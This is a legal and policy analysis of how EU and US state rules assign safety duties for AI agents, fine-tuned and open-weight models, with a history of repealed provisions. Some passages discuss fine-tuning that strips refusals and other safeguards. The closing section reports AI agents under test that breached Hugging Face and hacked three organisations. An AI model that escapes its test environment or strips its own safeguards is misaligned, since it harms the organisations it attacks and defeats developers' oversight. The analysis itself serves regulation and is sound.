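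Until December 2027, a company that builds a recruitment agent therefore has no duty under these rules to monitor it or report an accident. If the agent runs on a signatory's model and leads to a serious incident, the model's developer must report the incident once it learns that its model was involved. The developer may never find out, because the rules do not yet require the company that built the agent to tell anyone.

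Some systems will remain outside the rules even after these dates. A company that lawfully puts a type of system on the market before the relevant date can keep offering it without new duties until the design changes significantly. Companies often change their scaffolds, so many agents would probably lose this exemption quickly. To keep it, a company might put off useful improvements or describe a major new tool as a minor update.

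Misuse leaves a more lasting gap. Wilson Sonsini notes that, under the draft guidelines, foreseeable misuse is not in itself part of a system's intended purpose. If criminals use an ordinary coding agent to attack a power station, the agent does not become high-risk for that reason. The developer's duty to assess systemic risk then matters most, because the criminals will not comply with monitoring duties.

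### The developer or the builder

There is a good case for making the model's developer responsible for the capability that scaffolds add. The developer can test one model with the best public scaffold and use the result for every customer. If 2,000 companies each had to spend $50,000 testing their own agent for hacking ability, the total would be $100 million, and most of them would lack the necessary experts. The developer can also change the model or its terms of access for everyone at once. And regulators could not hold the builders of some scaffolds responsible, because those builders are anonymous or criminals.

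But the security company, not the developer, chooses the agent's tools, its permitted targets and whether a person approves each step. If the agent attacks the wrong hospital because the scaffold lost the list of targets, the security company could have prevented the accident far more easily than the developer. A developer responsible for every such mistake would also have a reason to read its customers' requests more closely or refuse small customers.

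A scaffold's builder knows best how it will be used but may know little about the model. The builder usually can't see the developer's tests for dangerous capabilities, and a scaffold that works safely with one version of the model may behave differently with the next. It can also be hard to determine who counts as the builder when many companies contribute. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), a report by the European think tank CERRE, finds that AI supply chains are often far more complex and changeable than the AI Act's fixed roles suggest.

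It makes sense to divide responsibility by what each company can control. The developer should answer for what its model can do with scaffolds that are publicly available or reasonably foreseeable, and should keep testing the model with new ones. A company that builds an agent on the model should answer for the tools and permissions it gives the agent, for supervising it and for reporting accidents. If the builder creates something far more capable than any public scaffold, both should have to act, because the builder knows about the gain and the developer can judge whether it makes the model too dangerous.

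EU law already comes close to this division, but it mostly requires information to flow from the developer to the builder. Article 25(4) is meant to help the provider of the high-risk system meet its own duties. Under Article 73, incident reports go to the authorities, not to the model's developer. Neither article requires a builder to tell the developer that a scaffold has doubled the model's hacking score. A duty to do so could apply only to large gains in a short list of dangerous skills, and let the builder keep its code secret. Until a law requires such notice, developers can ask for it in their API contracts, but they can't rely on getting it from people who have downloaded the weights.

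## Who carries the duties for a model fine-tuned by someone else

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so regulators have to decide who counts as the developer of the resulting model. In the EU, a company that fine-tunes another developer's model takes on a developer's duties only if it changes the model significantly. A change usually counts as significant if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the original training compute, and very little fine-tuning comes close to that. California and New York have no separate rule for companies that modify another developer's model, and their definition of a frontier developer may leave no company responsible for some fine-tuned models.

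### The developer's own later training

The AI Act does not explain when a changed model becomes a new one. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) give the official interpretation. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding one, but the Commission bases its enforcement on these guidelines.

Under Section 2.2, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run, the main round of training that builds its general abilities. Anything the developer later does to the model, or has a contractor do, is part of the same lifecycle. The Commission chose this broad approach because developers also merge models, compress them and train them on each other's outputs, which makes it hard to say where one model ends and another begins.

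Suppose the developer in the running example releases a model in January and fine-tunes it on medical questions in March. In June it improves the model's programming, using half as much compute as the original training. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) points out that the one-third test applies only to other companies, so the developer still has only one model. It has to keep the documentation current and assess systemic risk throughout. The Commission suggests combining ongoing work with more thorough reviews at regular intervals and before important decisions, so even a developer that hasn't signed the Code can't assume that one assessment before release is enough.

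Responsibility is harder to assign when a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's API. The Commission says in a footnote that control over the weights may be an important factor in deciding who has modified a model. When the security company uploads its records of network tests, the developer's servers do the training and the developer keeps the resulting weights. The Commission could therefore treat the developer as the modifier, even though the customer chose the data, and the developer would remain responsible for the fine-tuned copy. A developer with 5,000 such customers could hardly assess every copy in full, so it would have to assess the fine-tuning service as a whole and screen the training files for dangerous material.

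### The one-third test

Under Section 3.2, a downstream modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats a modification that uses more than a third of the original training compute as an indicator of such a change.

For many language models, training compute is roughly 6 × P × D, where P is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. Training a model with 500 billion weights on 27 trillion tokens therefore takes about 8 × 10^25 operations. If the security company fine-tunes that model on 5,000 records of 10,000 tokens each, it uses 1.5 × 10^20 operations, about one part in 500,000 of the original training compute. To pass one third of the original compute, it would need about 9 trillion tokens, roughly 180,000 times as much text.

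The Commission chose a share of the original compute because, under the formula, training on the same data takes more compute for a larger model. A fixed threshold would catch light changes to large models and miss thorough changes to small ones.

If a modifier doesn't know and can't estimate how much compute the original developer used, it has to use a third of the threshold for the kind of model it started from. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other general-purpose model.

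These fallback figures can be much stricter than the normal test. A company that uses 10^25 operations to modify a model that took 8 × 10^25 to train is well below the normal threshold of a third. But if the original developer keeps its compute secret and the company can't estimate it, the company is at three times the fallback figure and probably becomes the provider. Anyone planning a large modification therefore has good reason to ask the developer for its training compute first.

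The Commission has been inconsistent about how firm the test is. In its guidelines, compute is only an indication, and the law firm CMS also treats the significance of the change as the core test in *General-purpose AI models*. According to the Commission's general FAQ, however, modifiers become providers "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original model's training compute. The FAQ refers to the guidelines for the Commission's interpretation, so the guidelines should take priority. Still, a modifier below one third could reasonably cite the FAQ if the Commission tried to fine it.

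Neither document explains how to count repeated fine-tuning. If three companies in a row each add 20% of the original compute, the final model has received an extra 60%, although no single company has added more than a third.

### The duties of a modifier that becomes a provider

Summaries differ on what a modifier must do once it counts as a provider. Orrick's limits the modifier's obligations to the modification, and the Commission's FAQ mentions only documenting the changes and the new training data. The guidelines support limiting the ordinary duties in Article 53 this way, but not the systemic-risk duties in Article 55.

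Recital 109 of the Act limits a modifier's obligations to its modification. Section 3.2.1 of the European Commission's guidelines applies this limit, so the modifier's technical documentation has to cover only the modification, and its copyright policy and public summary of training data have to cover only the new data.

Section 3.2.2, on models with systemic risk, contains no such limit. If the original model has systemic risk, the modified one counts as having it too. The new provider must notify the Commission and comply with the duties for such models. It therefore has all four duties in Article 55, and they cover the whole modified model.

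A modifier could still argue in court that recital 109 covers every obligation on the provider of a general-purpose model, including those in Article 55. That reading would be hard to apply. A company can write a separate document about its new training data, but it can't test the hacking ability of the fine-tuning alone, because the old and new training work together in one set of weights.

A modifier that signs the Code might save some work by using the original model as a safe reference model, but it would need to know the original well. The Code presumes enough knowledge only if the signatory developed the model or has everything it would need for a full assessment, including the weights. Someone who has only downloaded the weights doesn't have all of that.

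### Safeguards against other people's fine-tuning

Most modifiers stay far below the one-third threshold and have no duties as providers of a model. The original developer keeps its own duties. If it has signed the Code, its safeguards must also be sufficiently robust against "fine-tuning attacks", in which someone trains a model to undo its safety training (Measure 5.1 in the European Commission's text of the Code). The Code doesn't specify how large an attack the safeguards must withstand.

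Developers must also take into account how they release the model, because several common safeguards work only on their own servers.

| Safeguard | Model on the developer's servers | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model to refuse | Customers may get around it with prompts or, if the developer allows it, fine-tuning | Anyone with enough hardware can try to train it away |
| Filtering requests and answers | The developer runs the filter | Users can leave the filter out |
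| Vetting customers | The developer can close an account | No effect once copies circulate |
| Leaving dangerous material out of the training data | Limits what the model knows | Limits it until someone trains the model on the missing material |

Appendix 3.3 requires signatories to test their safeguards under such attacks during a full assessment. The tests must be more thorough the more a developer relies on a safeguard to accept a risk. The developer must also consider whether people have already got around its safeguards and how likely the safeguards are to become less effective.

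Suppose the developer in the running example sells a version that solves only 5% of the hacking tasks because it refuses most of them. Without refusals, it solves 35%. The developer's limit is 45%, so the risk stays acceptable even if someone removes the refusals, and the developer needs to test them only lightly. If the model without refusals solved 52%, the decision to release it would depend entirely on the refusals, and the developer would have to try hard to break them, including by fine-tuning. The Model Report must describe the safeguards' limitations and compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers draw out the model's full capabilities.

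The Code's definition of "model" may also make the original developer responsible for some versions made by others, because it does not specify who must have made them. One model can have many versions, for example with different fine-tuning, tools or safeguards. In a risk assessment, "model" generally covers all versions that together make up the systemic risk, including the most advanced ones, the most advanced ones with few or no safeguards, and those in wide use.

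If 2 million people used a version that another company had fine-tuned, the original developer could argue that a model's lifecycle includes only the developer's own work. But the Commission justifies the one-third test partly by saying that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how such large modifications will change the risk. This suggests that the developer can foresee the effects of at least some smaller ones. If the developer didn't assess those versions, nobody else would be required to.

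### Whose compute counts in California and New York

Both state laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations in total. In AGORA's copy of SB 53, the total includes the original training run and any fine-tuning or other material changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The clause does not expressly require the preceding model to be the developer's own. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) has the same clause. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) advises companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to check whether New York's law covers them.

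The duties fall on frontier developers. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes these as developers that have trained, or started to train, a frontier model. The statutes also require that the model be one "with respect to which the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold.

A company that continues training someone else's model counts only the compute it uses itself if the threshold is read narrowly. On a broad reading, the threshold includes the original training run, so the company counts that compute too.

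The narrow reading is stronger. If the earlier compute always counted, the extra condition would add almost nothing, because anyone who had trained a frontier model would automatically meet it. The broad reading could also make the security company a frontier developer for fine-tuning an existing frontier model on 5,000 records, unless a court found the modification too small to be "material". California's legislature wrote in its findings that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. It added that their models might pose catastrophic risks in future and that further legislation might then be needed.

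New York's definition of a "person" includes a "group of persons acting in concert", so two companies that planned the training together would probably have to add up their compute. California's definitions have no such entry. Both laws combine the revenue of affiliated companies, but neither expressly combines their compute.

### Training divided between two companies

Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and sells a copy of the weights to a second, unconnected company. The second company uses another 3 × 10^25 operations to make the model better at programming, and releases the result under its own name in the EU and the United States.

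A third of the original compute is about 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, so the second company meets the EU's test. It probably becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk, with all the duties in Article 55. The first company remains responsible for the original model.

The second company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that it will pass the threshold, which may be before training begins. If it commits to the training run on 1 March 2027, the notification is due by 15 March. If it has signed the Code, it must also approve a safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release, which leaves little time for a company that has only modified other developers' models.

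The result is close enough to the one-third threshold for measurement errors to matter. The Commission accepts estimates of training compute with a 30% error margin. A company that used 3 × 10^25 operations might estimate 2.4 × 10^25 in good faith and conclude that it was below the threshold. A cautious company with an estimate this close would notify the Commission anyway.

Under California and New York law, the two companies' combined total of 1.1 × 10^26 operations makes the result a frontier model. On the narrow reading, though, neither company is a frontier developer, because the first used 8 × 10^25 operations and the second used 3 × 10^25. Nobody would have to publish a transparency report or report a critical safety incident. On the broad reading, the second company would have these duties, and it would also need a safety framework if its revenue exceeded $500 million.

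The EU has a similar gap near its threshold. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations and another adds 2 × 10^24, the total of 1.1 × 10^25 is enough to presume systemic risk. But the second company added only 22% of the original compute, and the first never passed the threshold. The Commission has more ways to deal with this than the states do. It can treat the change as significant despite the lower compute, or designate a model as having systemic risk because of its capabilities or impact.

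### A fine-tune that removes refusals

Suppose the developer in the running example has published the weights of its model, which took 2 × 10^26 operations to train. A small software company fine-tunes a copy so that it no longer refuses to help with break-ins. The fine-tuning takes 1% of the original compute, or 2 × 10^24 operations. The company then offers the new weights for free to attract customers.

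The company's fine-tuning used far less than a third of the original model's compute, which would be 6.7 × 10^25 operations, and less than the fallback figure of 3.3 × 10^24. The company might still become a provider, because under the guidelines a significant change in systemic risk is enough, even if the model has gained no new capabilities. The Commission would have a reasonable argument for this if the model's refusals had been the main protection against attacks. But the Commission's FAQ would make it hard to punish a company that had relied on the one-third test.

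The original developer's duties under the Code depend on why it accepted the risk. If it assumed that people would remove the refusals, and the model solves 35% of the hacking tasks without them, the new version confirms what the Model Report already contains. If it relied on the refusals, and the model solves 52% without them, the developer's justification for accepting the risk has failed. It must then reassess the model and update the report within a reasonable time. It could stop offering the weights and withhold those of its next model, but it couldn't disable the copies people already had.

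Under the state laws, the software company is probably not a frontier developer. Even on the broad reading, its transparency report would not need a risk assessment, because its revenue is below $500 million. The original developer is a frontier developer but needs no new transparency report, since someone else modified and released this version.

The original developer might have to file an incident report if someone used the modified model to cause an injury. Critical safety incidents include the "unauthorized" modification of a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury. If the licence prohibited removing safeguards, the developer would struggle to argue that a modification removing them was authorised. If the licence allowed any change, this ground for reporting would probably not apply. A stricter licence could therefore increase the developer's reporting duties,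 though it is unclear whether the legislatures intended this.

### Downloadable weights

All of these rules are hardest to apply to models with published weights, because the developer loses control of the model and often can't find out who has changed it. Publishing the weights counts as deployment under both state laws, so a large frontier developer's risk assessment should cover foreseeable and material catastrophic risks from other people's fine-tuning. Under the Code, systemic risk can come from how vulnerable a model is to having its safeguards removed, and from how the developer releases it.

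A person who changes a model's weights may have no duties, even if the modification is very large. In the EU, a provider is someone who places a model on the market, which requires supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, whether for money or free of charge. A criminal who fine-tunes a model for private use does not supply it this way, and a hobbyist who uploads a modified copy might not either. In the Commission's example, a website that hosts someone else's model is not the provider.

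The developer of a model with systemic risk keeps its duties even if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence. Such a licence must allow people to modify the model, but it may include proportionate restrictions on uses that pose a significant risk to public safety. These restrictions are unlikely to stop a criminal, though they can deter a law-abiding company.

A developer can also stay outside the EU rules by clearly excluding the EU market in its terms. If a Canadian company downloads a model under such terms, builds it into an agent and sells the agent in France, the company counts as the model's provider under the guidelines, even if it hasn't changed the weights. If the model has systemic risk, the company would have to assess a model it didn't train, probably without access to the original developer's test results.

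The Code's duty to protect a model's weights ends when the developer publishes them. It also doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model with public weights. This exemption makes sense insofar as a thief would gain little from stealing the weaker model. But releasing one very capable open-weight model could remove the duty for many other models.

Stolen weights raise the same problems as published ones, but the developer also has to report the theft. Under the guidelines, the AI Office counts the theft of weights as a serious incident, even when the company has not signed the Code. On the question raised earlier, the AI Office therefore accepts that a cybersecurity breach can be a serious incident without other harm.

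The Commission says open weights contribute to research, innovation and economic growth, and independent researchers can use them to test a model's safeguards without the developer's permission. These benefits do not justify relying on safeguards that others can easily remove. Before publishing weights, a developer should judge the model mainly by what it can do without refusals, because some users will have that version. If those capabilities exceed the developer's limit, the developer should act before publication.

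### Compute as a test for downstream modifiers

The Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for a model's generality and capabilities. It is an even weaker measure of what fine-tuning adds. Davidson and colleagues found that fine-tuning with less than 1% of the original compute can bring large gains on particular tasks. Removing a model's refusals may require no new capability.

The relative threshold also allows more unassessed modification of the largest models. If a model took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, another company could use almost 10^26 more to modify it without reaching the threshold. That is nearly enough for a model trained from scratch to count as a frontier model under the state laws. If the original model took 1.2 × 10^25 operations, the limit would be only 4 × 10^24.

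Some of the compute behind a modification doesn't count. In distillation, a company trains one model on the outputs of another, often stronger, model. Under the guidelines, the company must count the compute used to generate those outputs if they are not public, but not the compute used to train the model that produced them. It can therefore benefit from a model that was expensive to train while staying far below the one-third threshold.

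The test can also cover harmless changes. A company might spend 40% of the original compute on teaching a model less widely spoken European languages and barely affect the model's ability to hack. The company could argue that the change is not significant, or give the Commission reasons why the model does not present systemic risk. But it would bear the burden of proof, its duties would continue while the Commission considered its arguments, and the Commission would not accept safeguards as a reason to remove the classification.

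The best argument for compute is that a company can estimate it before training begins, whereas tests of dangerous capabilities are reliable only once there is a model to test. One formula in the guidelines multiplies the number of chips by the seconds of use, each chip's peak speed and the average share of that speed in use. A company that runs 10,000 chips for 87 days, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second and averaging 40% of that speed, can expect to use about 3 × 10^25 operations.

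A Commission spokesperson similarly described the compute threshold for general-purpose models as fairly easy for companies to apply, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. The one-third test is harder to apply because it also depends on another company's compute, which may be secret. It is also hard for outsiders to verify. When California's Department of Technology recommends changes to the state's definitions, it must consider whether companies can tell in advance that a definition covers them and whether outsiders can verify this. Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, and it could propose a clear rule on whose compute counts.

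The Commission can add benchmarks and other indicators to the compute threshold for systemic risk, and it has promised to keep looking for other ways to measure generality and capability. Another option is a fixed compute threshold for fine-tuning, such as the 3 × 10^25 operations in a version of California's SB 1047 that the State Assembly analysed. This would be easier to apply than a share of an unknown number, but it would miss a fine-tune that removes refusals using a tenth of that compute or less.

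A better addition would be a rule based on the purpose of the change. A company that publishes a version of a systemic-risk model could be given limited duties if it deliberately removed safeguards or trained the model to be better at a listed dangerous skill, such as hacking or weapons design. It would have to test the modified model for that danger and inform the original developer and the AI Office. The company would know its purpose before it started, so this rule would keep the main advantage of a compute threshold, which is that companies can tell in advance whether the duties apply. Researchers who remove refusals to study them could be exempt if they kept the weights private.

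Such a rule would be harder to enforce than a numerical threshold, because companies could disguise their purpose or increase a dangerous skill by accident. It would also do little about anonymous uploads. But it would give the small software company in the example a clear duty without imposing it on thousands of companies that fine-tune models to answer customers' emails.

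## Provisions on third-party modification that did not become law

California and New York have no separate rule for frontier models that other people modify, but both legislatures have passed bills that covered such models. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have made the original developer partly responsible for altered copies of its model. The first version of New York's RAISE Act required developers to test whether others could make a model more dangerous, for example by combining it with other software. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025, but three months later the legislature replaced it with one that has no such requirement.

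### Modified copies under SB 1047

Senator Scott Wiener, who later wrote SB 53, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Its duties applied to "covered models", which took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. The final text, in LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024), also used the term "covered model derivative" for four kinds of copy:

- an unmodified copy
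- a copy with modifications unrelated to fine-tuning
- a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of over $10 million
- a copy combined with other software

The last kind would have included the security company's agent, a scaffold around an unchanged model. The bill defined "post-training modification" just as broadly. The definition expressly covered giving a model tools or data, removing its safeguards, and building it into other software.

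A company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of over $10 million, would have created a new covered model and become its developer. This compute threshold would always have been lower than the EU's one-third threshold for the same model, because a third of 10^26 is 3.3 × 10^25. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute threshold by regulation.

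The cost condition seems to have left a gap for cheap fine-tuning. If a chip costs $2 an hour and averages 4 × 10^14 operations per second, $10 million buys about 7 × 10^24 operations. The fine-tune in the earlier example, which removes refusals using 2 × 10^24 operations, would cost about $2.8 million. Under the bill's literal wording, the resulting copy is neither a covered model nor a derivative unless someone combines it with other software. This was probably a drafting mistake, since the bill covered unmodified copies.

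The original developer would have had to consider other people's derivatives when testing its model and choosing safeguards. Its safety protocol would have had to explain in detail how its tests assessed post-training modifications, including even cheap fine-tuning. The developer could not have released the model if the model or a derivative posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or $500 million in damage. Among derivatives, its duties to report incidents and to be able to shut models down would have covered only those it controlled.

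For as long as the model stayed in use, the developer would also have had to send the attorney general a yearly statement assessing the harms the model and its derivatives could cause. SB 53 has no equivalent.

### The first version of the RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the first version of the RAISE Act in June 2025. The text in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) defines a large developer as a company that has trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million on computing to train such models. Before deploying a frontier model, a large developer would have needed a protocol describing in detail how it tested for an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The tests would also have had to examine whether someone could increase that risk by misusing or modifying the model, running it with more computing power, combining it with other software or using it to create another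 frontier model.

This clause covered the main ways in which a released model gains capability, including larger token budgets, scaffolds and fine-tuning. It did not specify how thorough the tests had to be, so a developer might have tried only one public scaffold. But the developer would have had to keep records detailed enough for others to repeat its tests, which would have made a weak effort easier to criticise. It would also have had to review the protocol every year to account for changes in its models' capabilities.

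Some dangerous modifications would have required an incident report before anyone was hurt. A "safety incident" included a critical failure of the controls that limit people's ability to modify a model, if the failure gave demonstrable evidence of a higher risk of critical harm. SB 1047 had a similar rule.

The first version of the RAISE Act also counted some distilled models as frontier models. If a developer sold all its rights to a model, that version transferred the developer's duties to the buyer. The current law has neither rule.

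| Situation | SB 1047 | First RAISE Act | Current state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's public scaffold makes a released model much better at hacking | Developer covers it in its next yearly statement | Developer considers it in its yearly review if it counts as a change in capability | Nothing new unless the developer's framework promises it |
| A customer gets past the developer's fine-tuning controls, and nobody is hurt | Report within 72 hours if this demonstrably raises the risk of critical harm | Same | Probably no report |
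| A company fine-tunes another developer's 2 × 10^26 model with 4 × 10^25 operations | The company becomes the developer of a new covered model | No separate rule | No separate rule |
| A company spends $6 million on computing to distil a frontier model | No separate rule | A frontier model, with duties if the company counts as a large developer | No separate rule |

SB 1047 would still have left a gap when training is divided between two companies, as in the earlier example. The first company's model was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, so the rule on fine-tuning a covered model would not have applied to the second company.

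New York's legislators narrowed their bill before they passed it. An earlier Senate print required a yearly independent audit. It also attributed harm by another person to the developer if the developer's activities had made the harm "substantially easier or more likely". The version that passed did not require an audit, and it attributed such harm to the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the other person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. Legislators kept the testing clause, so they evidently thought a developer should test for other people's modifications even if it was not responsible for all the harm that followed.

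### The governor's memo and section 1427(3)

Hochul signed the bill after the legislature agreed to pass a "chapter amendment", a tool for negotiated changes that MultiState describes in *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine quotes her signing memo in *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. According to the memo, an incident report on a model that an "unaffiliated third party" has modified "may describe limitations on the frontier developer's knowledge" of the incident.

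The amending bill, S8828, contains no such sentence. It repealed the whole first version, including the testing clause, and replaced it with a new article. The sentence is also missing from the final law on incident reports, as published in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1422*.

By its own terms, the first version took effect on 19 March 2026, 90 days after Hochul signed it. Eight days later, she signed the amendment, which moved the start to January 2027. The testing clause may therefore have been in force for about a week, too briefly to matter in practice.

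The sentence's absence makes little difference to a developer, because the law requires little detail in an incident report. If a fine-tuned copy of its model injured someone, the developer could write that it had neither the modified weights nor the logs.

In *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, the lawyers Berman and Oberfield (2025) interpret the memo as letting developers qualify their liability by distinguishing what they controlled from what third parties controlled. Their interpretation goes further than Hochul's wording, which concerns only what a developer knows. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) stays closer to her wording.

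Section 1427(3) is the law's only clause on other people's responsibility (New York State Senate, *Section 1427 Violations*, 2026). It lets a large frontier developer argue that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for a harm. The June 2025 bill already had a nearly identical clause, so section 1427(3) did not replace the sentence in the memo.

Section 1427(3) probably matters most in lawsuits under other laws, because the RAISE Act gives victims no right to sue. If someone harmed by the modified model sued the developer for negligence, the clause would prevent them from arguing that the RAISE Act had removed this defence.

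### The reasons given for the changes

Newsom objected mainly to how SB 1047 chose which models to regulate. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he wrote that focusing on the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also criticised the bill for ignoring whether a system was used in high-risk settings and for applying strict standards to basic functions. He did not mention derivatives or fine-tuning, but his point about settings is, if anything, a reason to pay more attention to what others build on a model. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, called the veto "an unnecessary and dangerous gamble with the public's safety" in a press release from the California State Senate.

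California then turned to SB 53, a bill based on disclosure. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) calls it "much narrower than its predecessor" and lists the changes that legislators made to meet opposition. One change limited some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm, which probably explains why the unauthorised modification of weights is reportable only after an injury. None of the listed changes concerns derivatives.

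In New York, Berman and Oberfield report, Hochul wrote in her memo that the first version imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". She may have been criticizing the testing clause, which did not specify how many scaffolds a developer had to try or how much computing power it had to use. But the text that replaced it is no more specific about testing.

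Industry came closest to objecting to the testing clause in a May 2025 coalition letter, R Street Institute's *Multi association letter RAISE Act* (2025). The signatories opposed a "prophylactic, pre-deployment regulatory regime" and its mandatory reviews, tests and audits. In its *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025), the industry group Tech:NYC welcomed the alignment with California as a step towards "reducing patchwork policy".

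Lapowsky reported in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat* that Hochul had proposed replacing the entire bill with California's text. A super PAC funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had just released an advertisement attacking Assembly Member Alex Bores, one of the bill's two sponsors. An unnamed source thought the advertisement had scared the governor. Her spokesperson replied that campaign donations did not affect her decisions. "They just let China off the hook," said another source, criticising the loss of the distillation rule, which was meant to cover companies such as DeepSeek.

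The sponsors presented the result as a partial victory. They had won back the 72-hour deadline for incident reports and a new state office, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), but had lost the ban on releasing unsafe models and the use of computing costs to decide which companies the law covered. Bores told the magazine that New York had proved SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety". Neither he nor his co-sponsor, Senator Andrew Gounardes, mentioned the testing clause.

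### The history as a guide to the current laws

A developer could argue that both states considered a duty to test for other people's modifications and decided against it. In New York, the drafting gives this argument some support. The drafters kept the clause on other people's responsibility in the replacement and corrected a mistaken reference in it from "this subdivision" to "this article". They therefore reviewed at least part of the old text and chose what to keep, and they left out the testing clause.

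The argument is still fairly weak. California's legislators voted for the rules on derivatives, but Newsom vetoed the bill for other reasons. New York replaced its whole article at once, so the repeal doesn't show what legislators thought of any single clause. A legislature can also drop an express testing duty without meaning to let developers ignore the risk. New York's enacted findings in S8828, published by the New York State Senate, call for care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". A court would probably give these findings more weight than a repealed clause.

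SB 1047 covered copies of a model combined with other software, but excluded harm if the model had not materially contributed to the other software's ability to cause it. SB 53 and the RAISE Act keep a shorter form of this exclusion in their definition of catastrophic risk, without the rule on copies. The exclusion would be unnecessary if harm caused through other software never counted, which is another reason to think that developers must consider scaffolds.

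The history is less helpful on what "substantially modified" means in SB 53. SB 1047's definition of a modification included new tools, so California's legislators may have understood the word broadly when they passed SB 53 a year later. A developer could argue that the legislators chose not to reuse that broad definition.

Hochul's memo supports the narrower point that a model modified by a third party could still be one of the developer's own frontier models. She apparently thought so, because she assumed that a developer might report an incident with such a model. But she referred to an incident report "if any", which leaves open whether the developer has to file one. The legislature also left her sentence out of the law, so it is weak evidence of what legislators intended.

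However it is interpreted, this history does not add any duty to the current laws. In the earlier example of the public hacking scaffold, New York's attorney general could not use the repealed clause to demand a new test. The state's new office can do more, because its rulemaking power expressly covers information after a critical safety incident. It could, for example, require a developer to explain what it knew about modified copies of its model.

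## How the duties are enforced and what could change them

The European Commission can test a developer's models, restrict them on the EU market and fine the developer a share of its turnover. California and New York rely mainly on developers' reports and on lawsuits by their attorneys general, with penalties that a large company could easily pay. Both states' laws cover only models above a compute threshold that many new models may not reach. A bill in Congress would replace much of these state laws with federal rules.

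### The Commission's powers

Lawfare's *How Much Power does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the AI Office could only engage with developers informally before 2 August 2026 but can now compel them. According to The Next Web, the EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June 2026 to share it. The Commission can now demand access for an evaluation. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the developer in the running example, with revenue of $2 billion, the maximum is $60 million. For a start-up with revenue of $80 million, 3% would be $2.4 million, so the maximum is €15 million.

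Elisabetta Righini of the law firm Sidley Austin told The Next Web that developers can be fined for refusing to provide information, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation. This could help the AI Office check how developers respond to new scaffolds. Suppose it asks how a model performs with the public hacking scaffold from the earlier example, and the developer gives its old score of 35% although it has since measured 52%. The Commission could fine the developer for that answer alone, without first proving that the developer should have reassessed the model. The AI Office could also run the scaffold itself.

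Such checks require experts, and the AI Office has few of them. Before the enforcement powers took effect, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. If 15 companies have models with systemic risk, that is fewer than three people per company. Fortune (2026) reported that the EU was expanding the office by the end of July.

The AI Office can also learn of problems from outsiders. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a complaint channel for companies that build on general-purpose models and a secure tool for whistleblowers. The security company could complain if the developer refused to provide required documentation, and an employee of the developer could report that an updated Model Report left out bad test results. A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts can also alert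 the office to systemic risks. According to the European Commission's list, its members include Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald, who are both named as authors in the Code's safety chapter.

It is unclear how strictly the Commission will use these powers. Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that the AI Office spent the previous year helping companies comply and holding "technical compliance dialogues" with them, while the EU's data protection board and its fundamental rights agency have called for strong enforcement. The Commission also faces pressure from Washington. President Trump threatened the EU with substantial tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law.

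### Agents that left their test environments

The Commission's first big enforcement case may concern models that companies were still testing. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. On 31 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked into three other organisations during tests. Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was already in talks with both companies that day.

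Both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which relies on a report by Euronews. Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, described the requests in October without naming any companies. She said the first ones had gone to providers of the world's most advanced models and covered issues such as security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used.

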